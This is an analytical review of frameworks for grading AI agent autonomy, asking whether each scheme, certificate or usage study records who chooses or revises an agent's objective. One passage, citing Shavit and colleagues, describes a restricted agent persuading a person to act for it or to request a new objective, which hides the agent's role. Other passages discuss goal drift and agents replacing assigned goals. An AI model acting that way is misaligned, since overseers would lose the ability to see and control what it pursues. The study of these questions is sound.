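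Suppose the company runs two copies of its research agent and lets only one choose its own projects. Both copies use the same model and can generate goals equally well, so by the wording of the scale they have the same level of goal complexity. Their profiles don't show the difference in what the company allows. The same is true of two agents that differ only in whether they must ask before revising an objective.

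Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that profiles change when developers alter an agent's tools, architecture or deployment, so perhaps a restriction could lower the grade. Their examples mostly involve additions, such as giving a model memory, reasoning or access to external software. If the company removed the code that lets an agent add new goals, the agent would lose that ability and its grade should fall. Instructing the agent to "work on assigned jobs" would not remove the ability.

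The autonomy scale mixes what a system can do with how people should use it. A.5 describes an ability, since the system "is able to" work without oversight, but at A.2 the principal "must remain engaged", which sounds more like a rule for using the system. Lassiter and Bent count this scale among the many evaluations of autonomy that rely on capability. They side with Feng and colleagues, who hold that developers decide how autonomous a system is. On that view, developers would also decide how much authority an agent has to choose its objectives, and an assessor could record that decision without testing the model.

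Bent reports a distinction that comes closer to separating ability from authority. In 2024 Whitt, writing for a non-profit advocacy group, used "agenticity" for how well a system can achieve complex goals with little supervision, a definition taken from OpenAI. He paired it with "agentiality", the degree to which a system is "actually authorized to ably represent the end user". Bent mentions the pair to warn that policymakers are already citing definitions researchers haven't agreed on. The distinction is still helpful, but agentiality is about authority to represent somebody in general. For example, a homeowner could authorise an agent to handle all her dealings with her electricity company and still expect to decide for herself whether the bill needs cutting.

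Authority can also come from more than one party. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, the system deployer who builds a product around the model, and the user who gives the agent its goals for a particular occasion. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI developed the model, another company built the application and wrote its standing instructions, and a customer says which meetings to arrange. The customer might be happy for the assistant to find other work, but the application company may have limited it to scheduling. A record of who may choose the objective would have to include who gave the permission and how far it extends.

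Official definitions tend to assume that the user keeps the authority to set goals. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 papers on the subject, quotes Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which describes agents as planning and acting over several steps "to achieve a user-defined goal". An agent permitted to define its own goals would fit that description badly, even if its owner had granted that permission carefully.

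Withholding authority doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to its objective. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* reports that agents working for a long time remain prone to goal drift, gradually moving away from their original objective because of distractions or accumulated errors. This drift happens without authorisation and requires no special ability to form goals, so an agent at GC.1 might drift and its grade would not show it.

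Shavit and colleagues describe a more deliberate way around a restriction, in which an agent that may not take some action, but may send emails, could persuade a person to take the action for it. Presumably an agent that lacked the authority to adopt a new objective could likewise talk its user into requesting it. The user would then have approved the objective, and anyone who checked only the final request would conclude that a human had chosen it.

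## Scales that mention who forms the objective

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention self-generated goals only at the top of a scale that otherwise measures difficulty. Other researchers have included forming objectives in autonomy, or have specified who keeps control over forming them.

### Zeigler's three levels

Zeigler (1990), in *High autonomy systems*, treated autonomy as a design goal that would need both artificial intelligence and control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, revived three levels of autonomy that they credit to his work:

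1. The system achieves set objectives.
2. The system can adapt to changes in its environment.
3. The system can develop its own objectives.

They preferred these levels to a six-level scale for vehicles because Zeigler's are simple and allow for an agent that develops its own objectives.

The paired-case test gives a fairly clear result here. An agent that cuts an electricity bill because the homeowner asked is at Level 1 or 2, and one that decided to do it itself is at Level 3. The main complication is that Level 3 describes an ability, so if the first agent could also have come up with the idea, a strict assessor would put both at Level 3, whatever the homeowner allows them to do.

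Only the step from Level 2 to Level 3 concerns where objectives come from. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 concerns adaptability, and the descriptions don't specify whether a Level 3 system must also meet Level 2. A household agent might choose its own chore each morning but fail whenever somebody moves a chair. If the levels are cumulative, this agent is at Level 1, and its grade doesn't show that it chooses its own chores. GC.5 has the same problem. If the levels aren't cumulative, the agent is at Level 3 and outranks a very adaptable agent that works only on request.

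Level 3 also combines several decisions about an objective. An agent has developed an objective whether it suggests the objective and waits for approval or starts work on it without telling anyone.

The description of the highest level mentions only developing objectives, but Adewumi and colleagues, in their argument about existential risk, also put an AI that modifies its human-assigned goal at that level. An agent that may replace the objective a person gave it therefore gets the same grade as one that never had a person's objective.

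They call a Level 3 system "fully autonomous" only if it also lacks responsible human oversight, so they would accept an agent that develops its own objectives under proper supervision. They also argue that lethal autonomous weapons at Level 2 would be enough for an existential threat if nobody oversaw them responsibly. This fits the view that the authority people retain matters more than where goals come from.

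Adewumi and colleagues cite the similarly titled paper by Mitchell and colleagues in support, but the two groups object to different systems. An agent that writes and runs new code to answer a user's request is fully autonomous on the smolagents scale, but may be only at Level 1 or 2 on Zeigler's. Adewumi and colleagues count an unsupervised agent that chooses its own objectives as fully autonomous, even if it can only call functions that a programmer wrote. Mitchell and colleagues place that agent below their top level. A law against "fully autonomous AI" would have to specify which kind of system it banned.

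### Totschnig and the final goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, observes that engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it operates without human guidance, and that they assume it has a fixed goal by which to evaluate its actions. In philosophy, autonomy usually means the capacity to "give oneself the law", or to decide one's own goal or principle of action. Totschnig reserves "full autonomy" for this stronger capacity, so this third meaning of the phrase includes setting one's own final goals by definition.

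He argues against a widespread view that no artificial agent could have this capacity because no rational agent would change its final goal. Suppose an agent's final goal is the lowest possible electricity bill, and it considers switching to the goal of the cleanest possible supply. It has to evaluate the switch by the goal it has now. Let *U* measure success at lowering the bill and *V* measure success at getting clean power. After the switch, the agent would choose whatever maximises *V*, such as a wind farm's expensive tariff, so it expects that

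E[*U* | switch to *V*] < E[*U* | keep *U*]

and it keeps its goal. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, explains why this matters for safety. If rational agents never choose to change their goals, then people who want a friendly AI need to work out how to express friendliness as a utility function, the measure that the agent maximises.

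Totschnig replies that the argument relies on questionable assumptions about goals and values. As Dennis describes Totschnig's position, an intelligent system would need a complex understanding of its goals to be able to change them, and its values would govern the change. Totschnig concludes that a general AI may well modify its final goal as it comes to understand the world better.

How far the inequality applies depends on what counts as the goal. If the goal is a fixed quantity written into the program, the inequality is hard to avoid. If the agent has to understand the goal, such as a good deal for the household, then learning more could change what it pursues. Dennis, writing as a computer scientist, concentrates on this gap between a measurable quantity and a more abstract goal. A language-model agent usually gets its objective as a sentence in a prompt and doesn't calculate expected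 utilities, so the inequality probably provides little assurance about how it will behave.

Totschnig's criterion is stricter than Zeigler's top level because it concerns final goals. Suppose a homeowner installs an agent to save her money, and the agent decides to start with the electricity bill. A lenient assessor might say the agent has developed an objective, but the final goal of saving money is still hers. The criterion is also a single threshold, so it can't rank two agents that both fall short of it.

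*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* also has a threshold, but a system must meet it to count as agentic at all. The paper defines agentic AI as systems that "generate, prioritize, and modify their own objectives". This definition covers both selecting and revising objectives, but taken literally it excludes any agent that only works on request.

A scale can also mention goals in its definition of autonomy without scoring them. *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* defines autonomy as the ability to generate goals, tasks and actions without explicit external instruction, but assesses it through self-awareness, explainability and safe behaviour. The self-awareness tests include checking whether a system can estimate its own uncertainty and withhold unreliable answers. A cautious chatbot that never does anything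 unasked could score well on these tests.

### Levels for biomedical research agents

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*, grade agents on a task that seems close to choosing an objective, forming a scientific hypothesis. They define four levels across three areas of research, and also describe how scientists and agents divide the work:

| Level | Hypothesis | Experiment | Reasoning | Division of work |
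|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI agent | None | Models perform predefined tasks | None | Scientist defines the hypothesis and tasks, and completes the tasks |
| 1: Assistant | Simple, narrow hypotheses built directly from existing knowledge or data | Narrow protocols, using computational and laboratory tools | Strong reasoning on a selected task; summaries of findings | Scientist defines the hypothesis and tasks; agent completes the tasks |
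| 2: Collaborator | Hypotheses that explicitly continue known trends and literature | Rigorous protocols, a broad range of tools and statistical analysis | Interprets findings and considers alternative explanations | Scientist proposes a hypothesis and refines it with the agent; agent defines and completes the tasks |
| 3: Scientist | Creative new hypotheses that extrapolate indirectly from existing knowledge | Develops methods that make new kinds of experiment possible | Refines its approach from results and draws clear conceptual links | Scientist and agent form the hypothesis together; agent defines and completes the tasks |

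An agent must meet a level in all three areas to reach it. If *H*, *E* and *R* are its levels for hypothesis, experiment and reasoning, its overall level is

*L* = min(*H*, *E*, *R*)

An agent at Level 3 for experiments but Level 2 for the other two areas is therefore at Level 2. Likewise, brilliant ideas don't raise the overall level of an agent with mediocre laboratory skills. When they wrote, Gao and colleagues knew of several Level 1 agents, including ChemCrow, which supports work in organic chemistry, but none at Level 2 or 3.

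The hypothesis column measures originality, while the last column describes who decides on the hypothesis. At Level 1, the agent can formulate simple hypotheses, but the scientist defines the one they test. Even at Level 3, the scientist and agent form it together. An agent that invents and adopts a hypothesis without a scientist is more independent than any agent the last column describes, but it can't score higher than Level 3, and it may score only Level 1 if its hypothesis is obvious.

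A hypothesis is usually a subgoal, so an agent can choose many hypotheses without choosing what the research is for. In one of their examples, a scientist proposes that a drug works for some patients with a genetic form of epilepsy. A Level 2 agent looks for subtypes of the disease and the genes behind them, predicts which patients would benefit, and tests its predictions in the laboratory. If the agent gives up on one gene, it still has a reason to examine another, but it has no reason to examine either if the scientist loses interest in who benefits from the drug.

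*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* also lists hypotheses and research objectives as separate things that an agent might develop. A review of cancer research agents, *Autonomous AI research agents in pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma immunology*, defines a research agent as one that adapts its next step to its results but stays "within a defined objective and permission boundary".

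Some of the Level 3 examples come closer to choosing an objective. In cell biology, a Level 3 agent "proactively identifies critical unresolved problems in drug resistance", based on criteria such as available data and patients' needs. A scientist who picked a problem this way would probably say she had chosen her research objective. But the agent works within a field somebody else chose, drug resistance, much as The AI Scientist invents its own research ideas within machine learning. The other Level 3 examples require less of the agent. In chemical biology, people might ask it to study how molecules move over longer periods than current methods allow. Gao and colleagues also expect Level 3 agents in cell biology to leave scientists the work of "ideation", which presumably includes deciding what is worth studying.

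Two laboratories could run the same Level 3 agent on drug resistance, with the scientists choosing the problem in one and the agent choosing it in the other. The agent would be at Level 3 in both laboratories because its abilities in all three areas would be the same.

The levels also account only for revision of subgoals, such as a Level 2 agent in cell biology refining its hypotheses as data come in. *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes a system called SAGA, which allows goal revision when early results suggest that the original objective may be unproductive. The levels would not distinguish SAGA from a system that had to keep its objective and find another way to reach it.

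### Goal ownership in supply chains

Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, state who owns the goal at every level. They adapted five levels from Feng and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Morris and colleagues to describe agents that manage supply chains. As the level rises, the agent takes primary responsibility at an earlier stage of the work:

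- At L1 it is responsible for executing tasks.
- At L2 it is also responsible for forming the tasks.
- At L3 it breaks the goal into smaller goals.
- At L4 and L5 it interprets what the goal means.

By design, the human owns the goal at every level, so no level covers an agent that adopts a goal of its own. The levels grade who decides what an underspecified objective means, which is one of the five decisions about an objective. For example, a factory manager might tell an agent to keep customers happy without holding too much stock. At L3 she decides what "too much" means, and at L4 the agent does.

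Trumpler and colleagues also propose a score that a company can calculate while an agent runs. Let *N* be the number of tasks, *N<sub>I</sub>* the number that the agent generated itself, and *N<sub>C</sub>* the number for which it consulted somebody. The initiative rate and consultation rate are

*IR* = *N<sub>I</sub>* / *N* and *CR* = *N<sub>C</sub>* / *N*

and the autonomy score is

*AS* = *w*₁ *IR* + *w*₂ (1 − *CR*)

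where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ aren't negative and add up to 1. A company that cares most about human control can give more weight to consultation.

Suppose an agent cuts a homeowner's electricity bill in 20 tasks and consults her on four of them, and the score uses equal weights. If her request to cut the bill counts as one task and the agent generated the other 19, its initiative rate is 0.95 and its score is 0.875. If the agent also thought of cutting the bill, its initiative rate is 1 and its score is 0.9. The difference between the scores is *w*₁/*N*, so it shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and with 200 tasks it would be only 0.0025. The score would change by the same amount if the homeowner had assigned one minor chore, such as downloading the meter readings. Since the framework distinguishes goals from executable tasks, a strict assessor might not count her request as a task,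 and then the scores would be the same.

Trumpler and colleagues write that goals may "emerge internally during execution", by which they mean subgoals or intermediate objectives that arise during planning. They also call the origin of goals and tasks central to assessing autonomy, although their formula includes the origin of tasks but not of goals.

Trumpler and colleagues tried the score in the beer distribution game, a standard simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order stock from one another without knowing future demand. A language-model agent ran each company for ten simulated weeks. Every agent began with three goals it couldn't delete: minimise its own costs, help keep the whole chain stable, and maintain a service level of at least 95%. They varied the prompts from L1, where the user drives every decision, to L5, where the user only watches,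 and ran 240 simulations.

The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.83. An agent could therefore score close to the maximum while working towards goals that people had written and locked. Most scores were high, so the prompts controlled autonomy rather weakly. The scores were also weakly linked to performance. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect for the other two companies.

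The software could have measured objective selection quite easily. An agent could attach each task it created to an existing task or leave it unattached, which made it a new high-level task alongside the original three. An unattached task may be a new objective. But the initiative rate counts both kinds equally, so an agent that added a fourth goal would score the same as one that added a step towards the first. A company could instead report the share of new tasks that are unattached, though someone would still have to check whether each was a new objective or a subgoal the agent had failed to attach.

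### Four kinds of authority in software engineering

Hasan and colleagues' metamodel, a template for describing how people and AI systems develop software together, also counts starting a task as a sign of autonomy. It grades authority rather than ability, and its levels combine the four powers in the table. Reconfiguring the collaboration includes changing who takes part or which constraints apply.

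| Level | Execute | Decompose | Initiate | Reconfigure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0: passive tool | No | No | No | No |
| AL1: suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No |
| AL2: delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No |
| AL3: proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes, within assigned work | No |
| AL4: autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hasan and colleagues call the list of four complete, but it doesn't include goal-setting. The metamodel gives each task a "goal", defined as the task's intended outcome, but doesn't record who wrote the goal or who may change it.

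Initiation comes closest to measuring who chooses the objective, because anyone who starts a new task presumably decides what it should achieve. A programming agent at AL3 might add a missing test to a feature that a colleague assigned to it. At AL4 it could decide that the product needs a new feature and start building it, which looks much more like choosing an objective. But AL4 also requires the power to reconfigure the collaboration. An agent that may start new features but can't change its team or its rules falls between the levels, and a strict assessor would put it at AL3 with the agent that only adds tests.

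None of the metamodel's powers lets an agent replace the goal of an existing task. An AL4 agent might get the same result by abandoning one task and starting another, though the metamodel doesn't specify whether the agent may abandon a task that a person assigned.

Hasan and colleagues illustrate the levels with a tool in which several AI agents write and rank software requirements. Two of the agents are at AL1 when they suggest requirements and at AL2 when they produce their own rankings. The user supplies the project's vision and scope in advance, so the level rises while the source of the objective stays the same. No agent in the example reaches AL3, so the example does not test the levels at which initiation matters.

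### Which schemes measure selection or revision

None of these schemes has a level between agents that only receive objectives and agents that adopt them on their own. A scale that ranks agents by how much they choose their own objectives would need at least one, perhaps for agents that propose objectives and wait for approval.

| Scheme | What rises with the grade | Objective selection | Objective revision |
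|---|---|---|---|
| Zeigler's levels, as Adewumi and colleagues use them | Adaptability, then developing objectives | Top level only | Top level, in their argument but not in the level's description |
| Totschnig's full autonomy | Nothing, since it is a threshold | Required | Required, for final goals |
| Gao and colleagues | Originality of hypotheses, skill in experiments and reasoning | Subgoals, and sometimes the research problem | Hypotheses only |
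| Trumpler and colleagues' levels | Responsibility for earlier stages of the work | Always the human | Not graded |
| Trumpler and colleagues' score | Share of self-generated tasks, and independence from consultation | At most one task among many | Not graded |
| Hasan and colleagues | Authority over tasks and collaboration | Implied by starting new tasks at the top level | Not graded |

Revising the objective gets even less attention than selecting it. Adewumi et al. and Totschnig both treat revision as something an agent either can or can't do, so neither distinguishes between an agent that asks before changing its objective, one that reports the change afterwards, and one that never reports it.

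## How levels are assigned to real agents and used

To decide which level of a scheme an agent belongs at, researchers have tried testing the agent, reading its code, reading what its maker has published and analysing records of its use. These methods draw on different evidence, so one might detect who chose the objective where another can't.

### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation, in which an agent runs on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) with a user available to help. The evaluators first choose a threshold *T*, the score that counts as success. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches *T*, it is at Level 5. If it falls short, the user helps as an approver would in the next round, then as a consultant would in the round after that, and so on until the agent reaches *T*. The user logs every intervention, and the evaluators then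 compare the log with the descriptions of the levels.

If *s<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the agent's score with the help that fits Level *ℓ*, the agent's level is in effect

*L* = max {*ℓ* : *s<sub>ℓ</sub>* ≥ *T*}

Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and *T* is 80%, or 40 tasks.

| Round | Help from the user | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (Level 5) | 31 | 62% |
| 2 | Approvals and passwords (Level 4) | 37 | 74% |
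| 3 | Feedback and preferences (Level 3) | 42 | 84% |

The agent passes in the third round, so it is at Level 3. A 70% threshold would put it at Level 4, and a 60% threshold at Level 5. If the developer only swaps in a better model and the agent then completes 41 tasks alone, it moves up to Level 5, although nobody has redesigned the user's role.

This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They say the evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent", but their procedure looks for the minimum involvement the agent needs to pass, and an agent can request more than it needs. For example, a developer might build an agent that shows its plan and waits a minute for comments before carrying on. In the first round nobody comments, so the agent carries on and passes, and the evaluators put it at Level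 5 even though its developer meant it to consult people. If the developer had made it wait indefinitely, it would have failed that round, so the design would have affected the result.

An agent with no way to accept help is at Level 5 by design, but if it scores below *T* when working alone, later rounds can't improve its score, so the procedure never assigns it a level.

The evaluation can't show who chose the objective, because the benchmark supplies it. Feng and colleagues mention OSWorld, with 369 tasks in ordinary computer applications, TheAgentCompany, with 175 tasks from a software company, and DiscoveryWorld, with 120 tasks in scientific discovery. To compare an agent that receives its objective with one that picks its own, evaluators would have to leave the second agent without a task, and then they would have no set task to score it on. If they gave both agents the task, both would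 be working on the evaluators' objective.

An agent that revises its objective could get a lower autonomy level for doing so, when it should get a higher one. An agent told to find the cheapest electricity tariff fails if it decides that clean power matters more and picks a wind farm's tariff instead. If the user steers it back to the request in a later round, it would pass with more help, and so get a lower level than an agent that kept to the request throughout.

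### Code inspection

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, grade agents by reading their code, which costs less than running them and avoids any harm the agents might do during a test. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems in which language-model agents talk to one another and use tools. They give each system a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes rather than a single level. The first two attributes in the table concern a system's potential impact, and the other three concern oversight.

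| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | What inspectors look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Tools set up for specific actions | Can run any code | Whether the developer has switched off code execution |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer | Container and browser settings |
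| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of agents | Flexible but finite | No set end | Limits on rounds or automatic replies |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user | `human_input_mode` set to always, terminate or never |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Display and logging functions |

Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications and then reached a consensus. Eight applications got the higher score for actions, and seven got it for human involvement. Before the researchers reached consensus, their overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which makes the code harder to review.

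The setting for human input can also be misleading. One agent in a system may talk to a person while running many others that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that seeks approval after every mouse click. They suspect the answer depends on which actions need approval.

None of the five attributes covers the objective. Cihon and colleagues deliberately leave out the "granularity of goals set or pursued by the agent" and suggest goal setting as a category for future work. They expect that inspecting code alone may not be enough to assess it, since goals depend partly on the model and on what happens while the system runs. The `human_input_mode` setting doesn't show who chooses the objective either. "Never" means the agent won't wait for a human after someone has started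 it, so the opening request doesn't count, just as it doesn't under the user roles.

Even so, code seems to me one of the better places to look. In Hugging Face's sample loop, an inspector could see whether the first item in the agent's memory comes from a user or from the model, and whether any later line lets the agent replace it. Inspection would be harder if the difference lay in a prompt, because an agent told to "find something useful to do" can have exactly the same code as one told to cut an electricity bill. Inspectors would have to read the prompts as well. Cihon and colleagues already do this to a small extent, since their middle score for actions depends on an instruction in the system's standing prompt.

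Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary evaluation but object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. This limitation matters less for objective selection than for most other properties, because an agent's starting objective is often written down before any interaction begins.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to grade 30 agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, without running experiments, and a second person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The levels therefore describe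 the agents mostly as their makers document them.

An agent had to meet minimum standards for autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with its environment and generality to enter the index. For autonomy, Staufer and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of level A.3, an agent that does most tasks independently but needs its principal for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues say this level corresponds to Level 2 on the scale of user roles.

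The match is loose, because an agent that consults somebody only about important decisions sounds more like Level 3, where the user is a consultant, than Level 2, where the user is a collaborator. This makes little difference to the index, which uses the standard only to decide what to include, but anyone who used the match to convert grades could put an agent a level too low. Neither description mentions who chooses the objective, so the conversion couldn't recover that information.

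The index reduces goal complexity, which has six levels in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile, to a yes-or-no question. An agent passes if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and can work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. Searching for a tariff, opening the page and saving the price to a file would meet the first condition. The second assumes that somebody has specified the task, even if only as loosely as "make money", the index's example of a high-level objective.

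The index also separates handling underspecified instructions from generating goals, two abilities that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine at GC.5. The entry standard for generality includes handling underspecified instructions, so all 30 agents are supposed to be able to do this. None of the four standards requires an agent to generate goals.

Staufer and colleagues then assigned levels using the user roles:

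| Type of agent | Usual levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1–L3 | The agent does one set of actions, then waits for the next prompt |
| Browser agents | L4–L5 | The user can do little to steer the agent once it has started |
| Company agents, while people design them | L1–L2 | People set the triggers, actions and guardrails, with help from AI |
| Company agents, once deployed | L3–L5 | An event such as a new email can start the agent, and nobody takes part in the task |

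Many products span several levels. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ranges from L1 to L4, depending partly on whether the user lets it act without approval. ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for its user, ranges from L2 to L4. A single level for either product would describe only one way of using it.

Two of the index's case studies come fairly close to a paired-case test of whether an agent's level depends on who starts the work. The browser agent Perplexity Comet is at L4 to L5 because it carries on by itself after a user types a request. Agents built on HubSpot Breeze, a business software platform, reach L5 when a change in a company's data starts them automatically. Both can be at L5, even though only Comet waits for a request.

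The Breeze agent didn't choose its objective either. Someone at the company filled in a template describing what the agent should do, and the agent waits for an event to trigger it. A manager who knew only that the agent was rated L5 and started by itself might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it chose its own objective.

Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition". They record user roles in a separate field, where the entry for Claude Code describes the user as issuing queries to which the agent responds. That field can show whether a person makes the requests, but it does not affect the agent's level.

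### Conversations and the Human Agency Scale

Records of use can show what people and agents did, rather than what a developer designed or a company advertised. Shao and colleagues applied the Human Agency Scale to a sample of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from between 25 April and 9 May 2026, of which 244,959 received a grade. The sample came from the ordinary chatbot and excluded Anthropic's agentic products, such as Claude Code.

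A language model graded each conversation, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of similar conversations, to protect users' privacy. They had developed the grading instructions on a public dataset. For each characteristic, they labelled ten conversations by hand. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they then revised the instructions until all the labels matched. Since they used the same conversations to revise and to check the instructions, the perfect score is weak evidence that the model would grade new conversations correctly.

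The model put 72% of conversations at H4, which in this study means the human leads and the AI assists. It put 18.2% at H1 or H2, where the AI does the task with little or no human input. The H1 and H2 share was 58.7% for making presentations and 53.3% for converting documents, but 4.9% for personal medical guidance. Nearly every kind of task had conversations across the whole scale, so the task alone didn't determine how much control people kept.

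The grades don't show who chose the objective, because a user begins each conversation. When the AI did nearly all the work, Shao and colleagues describe the initial prompt as the main human contribution. Someone who types "make me slides about our sales" and accepts the result has chosen an objective, yet the conversation counts as H1 or H2.

The study also found that most users gave the AI vague, high-level goals, and 41% of conversations got the lowest score for breaking the work into steps. About half of all conversations involved some friction, such as an error or a misunderstanding. In 42% of those, the friction had more than one source, typically a user who specified too little and an AI that then misread the request. AI systems therefore seem to decide part of the objective quite often, though the human agency grade doesn't measure this separately.

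### Anthropic's measurements of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers agents as well as chat. It informally describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides for itself "what to do and how to do it". On a natural reading, this includes choosing the objective, but most of the paper's measurements concern supervision.

One measurement is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Another is how often users let Claude Code act without approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users,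 so they seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. All these figures would be the same if Claude had chosen the task and the user had supervised it in the same way.

Anthropic also used Claude to score the autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' systems on a scale from 1 to 10. A low score means that the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means that it appears to be operating independently. Claude sees the instructions and conversation before each call, so an agent that picked its own objective might well score higher. But Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the ten scores and relied on Claude's general judgement, so nobody could tell from a score of 8 whether the agent chose its objective or only its method. Groups of calls for routine system checks averaged 8.0 and groups for cryptocurrency trading averaged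 7.7, although somebody probably set the purpose in advance in both cases.

The study contains one of the few measurements of objective revision, though only of revision by people. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, 5% happened because the user wanted to change requirements mid-task, and some of those changes would have concerned the method rather than the objective. When Claude stopped by itself, 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. These counts would miss an agent that replaced the objective without asking, because it would have no reason to stop.

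Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who sets the objective. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to the user or to Claude, and classified it as planning or execution. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions cover details such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

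Unlike the levels, this measurement has a category that includes the choice of objective, but that category also includes the choice of approach, which is part of the method. Suppose the user makes seven of a session's ten planning decisions, including the choice of objective. If Claude had chosen the objective instead, the user's share would have fallen from 70% to 60%. It would have fallen by the same amount if the user had chosen the objective but let Claude choose between two ways of reaching it. The model had already listed the decisions one by one, so Anthropic could presumably have counted objectives separately.

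The sample probably leaves out the most interesting cases because it contains only interactive sessions, in which a user and Claude take turns. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. An agent that starts on a schedule and looks for work would be excluded. The study also counts a session as successful if the person did what they set out to do, which assumes that the objective was the person's.

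### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government agency, non-profit organisation or company independent of the developer would issue each certificate, and other developers and agents could read it.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then grant the certificate or send the developer back to revise the agent or the argument. A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have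 to renew it.

Feng and colleagues expect several benefits from the certificates. Testers could focus on how L4 and L5 agents plan and on when L2 and L3 agents ask for feedback. Developers of multi-agent systems could avoid bad combinations, such as a group of L1 agents all waiting for instructions. The certificates might also correct a false sense of safety. An L5 agent that can earn money on its own and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval pose similar risks, but only the L5 agent would succeed in a test without a user.

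Assisted evaluation is poorly suited to checking such a certificate. An L3 certificate means that the agent won't operate with less involvement than a consultant gives, but the evaluation measures the least help the agent needs to succeed. An issuer would also need to test whether the agent still stops and asks when it could finish alone.

A certificate would not show where the agent's objective comes from. Suppose a company has a research agent certified at L4 for jobs that staff assign, then rewrites the agent's prompt so that it picks its own projects. The prompt is part of the specification, so the company should apply for renewal. But if the agent still seeks approval for the same consequential actions, the new certificate will also state L4. A certificate also would not show whether the agent may replace an assigned project halfway through.

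Certificates would also be limited because an agent's user can be another AI system. An L3 certificate would guarantee only that the agent consults the person or system that sent the request. A hospital that receives a message from such an agent couldn't tell from the certificate whether any person wanted something from the hospital.

### The TrustX risk tiers

Liu and colleagues have built the user roles into a tool that companies can already use, the TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework. An assessor picks the level that best describes an agent, then gives it 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve risk dimensions. These include human supervision, authority to act, access to systems, sensitivity of data and how easily people can undo the agent's actions. The result is one of three tiers:

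- Tier 3, high risk, if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at L5.
- Tier 2, medium risk, if the highest score is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5. Levels L3 and L4 also push a borderline case into this tier.
- Tier 1, low risk, if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Liu and colleagues designed the rule so that averaging can't hide one serious risk. In fact, the average never affects the tier, because it can exceed 1 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or 3.

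The tier determines which controls the framework recommends. Tier 1 calls for documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 for measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and Tier 3 for outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators. Some Tier 3 agents may also need approval from the company's board.

None of the twelve dimensions covers who sets the objective. The framework also includes Bommarito's checklist of agentic properties, but the answers don't affect the tier. Liu and colleagues describe even the agents they call autonomous as pursuing "user-set goals".

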